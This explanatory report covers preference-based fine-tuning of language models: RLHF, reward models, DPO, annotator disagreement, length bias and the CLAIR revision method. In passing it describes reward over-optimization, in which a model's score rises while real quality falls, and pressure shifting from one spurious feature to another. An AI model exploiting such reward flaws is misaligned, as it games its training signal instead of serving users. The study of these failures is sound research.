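# Underspecified preference labels and exploration in the fine-tuning of language models

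## How language models are trained on comparisons

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its developers first train it on a very large body of text. It can then write fluently but doesn't reliably answer requests well, so they fine-tune it by training it further on much smaller datasets that show the behaviour they want. One widely used kind of fine-tuning relies on comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training then makes the model being trained more likely to write answers like the chosen one. The original form of this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). How well the method can work depends on how much information each comparison records and which answers are compared.

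Comparisons caught on because people can often tell which of two poems or proofs is better even when they could not write a good one themselves. Nathan Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind RLHF in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the method. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used those rankings to train the model to give answers that people would rank highly.

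### One pair and its scores

Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Answer B says the colour comes from light interacting "with the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label "A over B" make up one preference pair. In the usual notation, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ is the losing one.

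To train on such verdicts, developers need to turn them into numbers, and nearly everyone does it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

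Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then the chance that a judge prefers A is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 7.39 divided by 10.11, about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because the chance depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

For convenience, the formula treats preferences as transitive, so someone who tends to prefer A to B and B to C should also tend to prefer A to C. In their survey of the field, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison.

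Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. For each preference pair the reward model scores both answers, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is small when the winner scores well above the loser. If the model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31, and the pair pushes on the scores nearly three times as hard (with a weight of 0.73 against 0.27). After many thousands of pairs the model can score answers that no annotator has read.

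People disagree, which limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the labelers who had supplied the training data, and 69.6% accurate for a held-out group. The loss also leaves the zero point of the reward scale arbitrary, so the team shifted the scores to make the answers their contractors had written average zero.

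### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Done without restraint, this goes wrong: the language model wanders into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, and the score rises while real quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

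$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. To estimate it, one samples answers from $\pi$, divides each answer's probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical.

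The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model in the sky example gives only answers A and B, each half the time, and A's reward is one point higher, then the best model gives A 52.5% of the time with $\beta = 10$, 73% with $\beta = 1$, and more than 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the model close to the reference model, while a small one lets slight differences in reward almost entirely determine its answers, even when those differences are errors in the reward model. Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, an answer with zero probability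 under the reference model still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward.

Nobody can compute this solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. InstructGPT approximated it with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model samples an answer, and the reward model scores it. The algorithm subtracts the penalty from this score and raises or lowers the probability of similar answers according to the result. The procedure needs several large models in memory at once and has a reputation for instability.

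### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution above and rearranges it to express the reward through the language model itself:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

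The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the reward-model loss from before, with the language model's own log-ratios in place of the scores, averaged over the pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

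The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training changes. At the first step the trained model and the reference model are the same, so both log-ratios are zero and the pair has a weight of one half. The update raises the log-probability of answer A and lowers that of answer B, and the weight shrinks as the gap between the log-ratios grows. With $\beta=0.1$, the model reaches the 73% of the earlier example once the odds of A against B have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If each answer is 50 tokens long and the two share the change equally, the probability of each token changes by about 10% on average. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even while the probability of the preferred answer is falling.

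Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, asking GPT-4 to compare machine-written summaries of forum posts with summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best setting. DPO was also far easier to run, and by late 2023 groups outside the large companies were releasing chat models trained with it. But while PPO applies its penalty for drifting at every step, Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO's constraint holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the model before it gets there, which makes overfitting easier.

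### Fixed answers and fresh ones

In the basic DPO recipe, developers sample two answers per prompt from the reference model, collect labels once, and train on the resulting dataset until they are satisfied. This offline training is cheap and lets a team reuse public datasets, because the DPO loss does not depend on how the answers were produced. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists this as an advantage, since the answers can come from a different model. The drawback is that, as training proceeds, the answers in the data differ more and more from those the model gives. Fixed data can also reinforce undesirable behaviors of the model that generated it, a risk that *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites as a reason to train online.

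Online training collects labels during training. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in rounds. In each round, the current model samples two answers to a prompt, and a human or a model labels the pair. The developers add the labeled pair to the dataset and update the model on everything collected so far before the next round.

The literature uses "online" and "offline" inconsistently. Raheja and Pochhi class PPO as online because it samples new answers throughout training. Xie and colleagues class the same pipeline as offline if the reward model was fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons. Their distinction is more useful because, in that pipeline, the reward model scores the new answers but no annotator sees them, so its mistakes stay uncorrected. InstructGPT is mostly offline by that definition. Ouyang and colleagues note that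 labelling and training can repeat indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from the models they had trained on example answers, and some from the PPO models.

Iterative versions of DPO generally beat the offline version on benchmarks. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments and identified a key factor in this advantage, the explicit preference model that iterative procedures usually add to label new pairs. Zhang attributes much of the advantage to factors other than the fresh answers. If so, some of the benefit should be available offline, and Zhang proposes an algorithm that first fits an explicit preference model and then trains the language model on its graded probabilities. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also defends continued work on offline methods, while granting that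 online learning may often give better results.

### Who labels, and on what instructions

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test that checked, among other things, how often their rankings matched the researchers' own. To save effort, each contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors also rated the overall quality of every answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as made-up facts or harmful advice. The reward-model loss uses only the order of the answers, not the ratings or the ticked boxes.

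The written instructions called for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and defined each word with examples. In the version for the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness outranked helpfulness for most tasks. The exception was when one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. While labelling the training data, however, the contractors had put helpfulness first. The same pair of answers could therefore have received opposite labels at different points in the project, even if every contractor followed the instructions correctly.

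Lambert describes commercial contracts in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks and the buyer throws out much of the early data. Lambert puts the cost of a small contract at around half a million dollars. Annotators often mark their preference on a scale of five or eight points, from "A much better" to "B much better", and developers usually reduce the mark to a winner and a loser. Companies also gather comparisons from their users by showing two answers side by side. In all these settings, the winner is only the better of the answers shown, and both may be wrong.

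Labels from a model follow the same format. A developer gives a strong language model the prompt, the two answers and some written guidance, and records its choice. Many teams use such labels to avoid collecting human ones, and according to Lambert the mix of the two in the latest commercial models is not public. Rafailov and colleagues offer some evidence on the quality of a model's judgements, although they used GPT-4 to evaluate finished models, not to label training data. On one set of summaries GPT-4 agreed with human judges 67 to 70% of the time, depending on the wording of its prompt, while the human judges agreed with each other 65% of the time. With the simpler wording GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to ask for concision as well. For some tasks a program can replace the judge by checking which of two solutions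 to a sum is correct, or whether a poem obeys the rule in the prompt.

### Two limits

The label on the sky pair records only that A beat B, whoever supplied it. A may have won because it was accurate, because it sounded confident, or because it named a mechanism, and a model that learned to produce any one of these qualities would fit the label equally well. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) calls this underspecification, meaning that the data fits several different outcomes of training. On this view, preference labels leave the direction of training open, and something other than the annotator's judgment determines it.

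The other limit concerns answers that appear in no pair, since a learner cannot be rewarded for answers it never tries. Xie and colleagues argue that offline methods, including DPO, can only reach behaviour that the initial model and its data already support well. They add that online labelling does not solve this by itself, because a model that samples its most likely answers may never produce a better one to which it assigns low probability.

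## When labels mix different standards

Two annotators who compare the answers about the blue sky may both judge carefully and still disagree. If one picks A because it is accurate and the other picks B because it is short and casual, the dataset then contains two contradictory labels. Written instructions can reduce such disagreement but not eliminate it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. Annotators who agree on what the words mean can still weigh the qualities differently. A project can also change how much weight it gives each quality, as OpenAI did between labelling its training data and running its final evaluations.

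Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was, which standard they applied or how tired they were. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions and learns from its users' comparisons. Most users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, so the majority have slightly less to read, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

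### How a weak majority outvotes a strong minority

Two answers and two groups of annotators are enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose that every annotator picks whichever answer they value more:

| Annotators | Value of A | Value of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.9 | A over B |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | B over A |
| Mean value | 0.6 | 0.94 | |

A wins 60% of the labels. The reward model's loss is lowest when the predicted chance of A winning is also 60%, so the fitted gap between the scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41 in A's favour, even though B has a much higher mean value. More labels from the same people would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. Training on the fitted scores amplifies the error. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best model under the fitted scores gives A about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% under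 the mean values.

The result depends on how decisive the annotators are. If each annotator instead chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using the values in the table as scores, the first group would pick A only 52.5% of the time, and the second group would pick B 73% of the time. A would then win just 42% of the labels, and the fitted scores would correctly favour B. Inconsistent choices carry some information about how much people care, but less as people become more decisive. If all the values in the table were 30 times larger, A would win 57% of the labels even if annotators still chose according to the formula.

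### The Borda count

With more than two answers, it's less obvious what the fitted scores represent. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they rank answers by the Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers in the set:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels in which $a$ is preferred to $b$, with $p(a,a) = 1/2$. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate points based on their rank on each ballot. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear.

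The proof rests on what happens at the lowest point of the loss. There, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$ across its opponents, and the right side is the number it actually gets. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score, whatever reasons the annotators had for their choices.

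A ranking by Borda count can differ from a ranking by mean value even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher mean in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers. For 60% of annotators the first answer is worth 10, and for the rest it is worth 0. For 90% the second is worth 3, and for the rest it is worth 1. The third is worth 2 to everyone. The first has the highest mean value, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. But the second beats the third 90% of the time, which raises its Borda count to 0.60, against 0.57 for the first, so preference training would favour the second answer.

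An answer's Borda count also equals its average percentile in the annotators' private rankings, so a top-ranked answer counts the same whether the annotator badly needs it or mildly prefers it. That hurts the low-income students in the admissions example. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to intense preferences could be dangerous too, because it would favour people with the most extreme views. They also point out that voters in Borda count elections can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Annotators who wanted to steer a model could do the same.

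Hidden context is harmless when it adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, independently of the others, because the Borda count and the mean value then give the same ranking. General carelessness might come close to this. The Pell Grant case is different because the disagreement concentrates on one kind of answer.

### Which answers are in the data

An answer's average win rate depends on which answers it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO and shows how sensitive the ranking can be to the mix of sampled answers. In one example, half the users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest mean. DPO ranks it top when the third answer makes up 2% of the samples, but ranks the first answer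 top when that share rises to 4% and the users' values stay the same. Unlimited data would not remove this effect.

The same paper gives an example in which training favours an answer that nobody strongly wants. One third of users love long summaries, one third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Short and long summaries tie for the highest mean value, yet medium ones come first in the Borda count. They win only about 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, but a small $\beta$ can still make the trained model strongly favour them.

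If the labels are anonymous, a better loss function cannot ensure that an algorithm learns which option people value more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations in which everyone values A at 0. In the first, half of the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B's mean is 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its mean is −1. Both populations produce labels split evenly between A and B, so an algorithm that receives only the labels must give the same output for both and will be wrong about at least one.

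### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues do not claim to recover the mean. Their proposal, distributional preference learning, aims to detect where hidden context matters. The reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{\sqrt{s_w^2+s_l^2}}\right)$$

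where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term inside the logarithm is the chance that a score drawn for the winner is higher than one drawn for the loser. When annotators keep contradicting one another about an answer, the model can fit their labels by widening that answer's distribution. A second version spreads probability over ten fixed score values.

To test the method, the team used a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each kind of label separately and on the mixture, then calculated how much of the variation in scores the prompts and answers explained. With the simpler version of the method, they explained 89% for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the mixture. The method detected the conflict without any information about which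 standard each label reflected.

The team tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. For the ten-value version, the rate was 32.1% when the researchers compared answers by average score. It fell to 13.4% when they used the bottom 1% of each answer's distribution, because harmful answers tended to have wide distributions. The ten-value version's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

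These results come from testing reward models on ready-made answers, and the researchers did not go on to train a chat model. In the original data, the prompts often revealed which standard a label followed, since the harmlessness prompts mostly tried to provoke bad behaviour. To make the standard harder to guess, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. Where GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

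Predicting a distribution for each answer does not avoid the impossibility result either. In the example with the 60% majority, the simpler version fits the labels when the fraction inside $\Phi$ is about 0.25, so A has the higher mean in every solution. A small gap between the means with narrow distributions fits as well as a large gap with wide ones. The model can learn more about the spread when it has many answers to compare, but Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when its estimates are accurate.

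### How often annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often annotators disagreed in two datasets built largely from requests that people had sent to chatbots. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each labeled by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000, each scored by three to five. The team counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

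The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes. A pair can have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
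| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two refusals in different styles | 20% | 0% |

The samples were small, and when three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (kappa just under 0.6). Still, annotators' mistakes account for a minority of the cases, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences between people.

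When people disagree about which answer is better, developers usually reduce their labels to a majority vote before training, and the public release of HelpSteer2 omits the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where people disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not solve this. The researchers also tried to identify the disputed pairs from the gap between a model's scores for the two answers, but this did slightly worse than chance.

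They also tried the distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues. It detected divided pairs slightly better than chance, scoring 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is chance. But it predicted which answer people preferred only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with about 66% and 68% for an ordinary reward model. A revised version, which also learned from ties and from whether a preference was slight or significant, matched the ordinary model's accuracy and raised the detection scores to 0.62 and 0.58. The revised version is useful for flagging possibly divided pairs in bulk, but it will often be wrong about a particular pair.

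### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Both studies treat a label as evidence of something the annotator wanted. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels reflect no preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research which found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often form a judgment on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A judgment formed this way, called a constructed preference, can be sincere and still change with the wording or the order of the options.

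Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with a difference of at least 15 points. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person could reasonably find balanced one day and evasive the next. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as showing no real preference, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, and they depend on the researchers' judgment of what anyone could have a preference about.

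In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues report that ratings differed by 15 points or more in 36% of comparisons between similar prompts, but some of these prompts did differ in harmfulness. On the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

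The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments bias the totals towards leniency. Another explanation is that people who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

They recommend building checks into label collection. Developers could repeat some items in a later session, reword others without changing their meaning, and swap the order of the two answers. They could then give less weight to annotators who fail these checks, and rewrite the task where the failures suggest confusion. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass every consistency check, so developers need interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to find different readings.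 Asking annotators about separate criteria could also help.

One objection is that repeating items adds to the cost of labelling, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. Another is that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a model can reasonably learn. They accept this for many constructed preferences but not where there is nothing to prefer. They also grant that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task than answering a survey question about abstract opinions, and that many labels probably reflect stable preferences, especially where one answer is clearly better. They leave open whether filtering labels in this way improves a reward model.

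### Averaging over people

A single score per answer can be reasonable even when people disagree. A developer who releases one model to people it cannot tell apart has to combine their preferences, and Shirali and colleagues argue that averaging is the natural way to do so. One reason is that comparisons determine each person's scores only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one person's scores leaves the ranking by average unchanged, but it can alter the ranking under a rule that prioritises the worst-off person. They also argue that a single policy may be preferable to a personalised one where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

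This is a good reply to the claim that a divided population needs many models, but it doesn't justify ordinary preference training, which aims at the Borda count. In the example with the 60% majority, B has the higher average, but A gets the higher fitted score. The argument also depends on one person's 0.9 meaning the same as another's, which comparisons cannot establish.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat high average value as a minimum requirement and work out how far training can fall short of it. They assume that values run from 0 to 1 and that each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in values multiplied by a number $k$, so a larger $k$ means more decisive users. If each user supplies one comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which the best achievable average is at least about $k/2$ times what the method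 delivers, or about five times when $k=10$. The worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad as this limit, and once training also has to keep the model close to the reference model, it grows exponentially with $k$ or is unbounded. Nash learning reaches the limit of about $k/2$. Without first fitting scores, it looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. These guarantees concern the worst possible population and give little information about a typical one.

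To do better, developers need information about who gave which label. Shirali and colleagues show that even a second label from the same annotator for each pair allows an approximate correction to the DPO loss. If every type of user labels every pair, a DPO-style loss can find the model that is best on average, but only by discarding all the pairs on which the types disagree. To use those pairs, developers would have to train a separate reward model for each type of user, which takes considerable computing and storage.

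## Which difference between two answers a label rewards

Even if developers knew who gave each label, they would not know which property of the winning answer it should reward. In the pair about the blue sky, A is more accurate than B, but it is also longer, more formal and more specific, and training has to divide the credit for its win among these differences. Machine learning researchers call this a credit-assignment problem.

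A simplified reward model shows how the credit gets divided. Suppose the model scores an answer by adding up a few features, each multiplied by a weight $w_j$. For one preference pair, let $d_j$ be the amount by which the winner exceeds the loser on feature $j$. The gap between the scores is then $\sum_j w_j d_j$, and a training step on the Bradley–Terry loss changes each weight in proportion to

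$$\Big(1-\sigma\big(\textstyle\sum_k w_k d_k\big)\Big)\,d_j$$

The factor in front of $d_j$ is the same for every feature. If A exceeds B by one unit each on accuracy, length and formality, all three weights rise equally. A second pair in which the accurate answer is shorter would push the weight on length back down. The data can therefore separate the features only if the features vary separately across pairs.

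Length is also easier for a network to detect than accuracy, because detecting it requires no knowledge of the subject. If the longer answer wins in 65% of pairs and the reward model can't judge accuracy at all, the best fit gives longer answers a bonus of $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, about 0.62. With $\beta = 0.1$, training on that score multiplies the odds of a long answer against an equally good short one by about 490.

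Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature spurious if the true quality of an answer doesn't depend on it once the other features are fixed. Length is hard to classify because the extra content in a longer answer sometimes makes it better.

### The pull towards longer answers

Winners in preference data are often much longer than losers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, traces this to the way developers make synthetic pairs. Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, a bias that *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) also lists among their known faults. Developers can also skip the judge and take the winner from a large model and the loser from a small one, which makes winners longer because large models write more.

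Reward models also tend to give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.37 for one 8-billion-parameter reward model and 0.27 for another, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some of that correlation may be justified, but training a language model on such scores can make its answers longer than they need to be. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B's average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 during reinforcement learning. When a variant of the training rescaled rewards to discourage unnecessary length, the average ended at 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the added text was evidently not needed for the improvement.

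Reward models can also be biased against longer answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions to mathematical problems. A rule that favours brevity would make this bias worse.

Developers can filter the data or penalise length. For the chat portion of its preference data, the Olmo 3 team kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues instead subtracted either 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had stayed at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues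 interpret this as training pressure moving from one spurious feature to another. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

### Revising an answer to make the winner

Filters and penalties deal with one known difference at a time. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* proposes to build pairs that have fewer irrelevant differences to begin with. The method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), starts with an answer from the model that the developers want to train. A stronger model then revises that answer. The original becomes the loser and the revision the winner, so no judge has to choose between them:

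$$y_l = M(x),\qquad y_w = \mathrm{Reviser}(x, y_l)$$

Here $M$ is the model being trained. The reviser is prompted to act as a teacher who must improve a student's answer with minimal changes, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copy every part that needs no correction. The reviser reasons about what to change before it writes the new version.

In the researchers' example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. The model miscounts in its first point and counts correctly in its second:

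| Part of the answer | Loser (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | Winner (GPT-4-turbo's revision) |
|---|---|---|
| First point | Paris has "only 2 out of 5 restaurants" | Paris has 3 out of 5, with their names |
| Second point | Paris has 3 out of 5 | Paris has 3 out of 5, or 60% |
| Verdict | Highly relevant | Highly relevant |
| Ending | Asks the user for a rating | Adds a remark on Paris as a culinary capital |

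The label should reward the corrected count. The revision also drops a question and adds a flourish about food, so even in this showcase pair the label rewards more than accuracy. Still, the two answers have the same outline and reach the same verdict, which two answers written independently might not.

Shared text helps because it cancels, at least approximately, in the DPO loss. A language model's log-probability for an answer is a sum over its tokens, each conditioned on the text before it. If two answers begin with the same $k$ tokens, their first $k$ terms are identical and cancel in the gap that DPO trains on, so the loss acts only on the first edit and what follows it. Matching sentences after the edit have different contexts, so their terms cancel only approximately. In the restaurant pair, the wording first differs in the middle of the opening sentence, well before the miscount,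 so the loss acts on most of the answer.

### Four datasets for one model

To test the idea, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. GPT-4-turbo did all the new judging, revising and answering. The researchers used two measures of how similar the answers in each pair were. The overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. The edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

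| Dataset | Winner | Loser | Overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of the loser | The model's own answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | The better of two of the model's own answers | The worse one | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two answers from other models | The worse one | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer, written afresh | The model's own answer | 24% | 1,607 |

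"On-policy" means that the answers come from the model being trained. The off-policy pairs come from UltraFeedback, the public dataset that supplied the prompts, and their edit distance is low partly because their answers are shorter. The CLAIR pairs are the most similar on both measures, though only modestly more so than the on-policy pairs. An average of 1,108 character changes, or roughly 180 words, is a lot for a minimal revision.

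The team then trained the model on each dataset with five objectives: DPO, imitation of the winners alone, a paired form of the KTO method, and two versions of its own loss, APO-zero and APO-down, which specify whether the winner's probability should go up or down. Each run made 18 passes through the data and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after every pass. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, whose model rankings closely match those from human votes. The team used the June and August 2024 versions, which have different questions. Before this training, the model scored 41.45% on the first and 40.5% on the second.

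The fairest way to compare datasets is to give each one the objective that suits it, which the researchers judged by the highest June score. These are the gains in points over the untrained model:

| Dataset | Best objective | June: best checkpoint | June: mean of 18 | August: best checkpoint | August: mean of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | APO-zero | 7.65 | 2.93 | 5.95 | 4.39 |
| On-policy judge | APO-zero | 4.65 | 0.02 | 5.35 | 2.19 |
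| Off-policy judge | APO-down | 2.70 | 0.64 | 4.80 | 3.52 |
| Stronger Preferred | Imitation | 2.45 | 0.49 | 5.05 | 2.73 |

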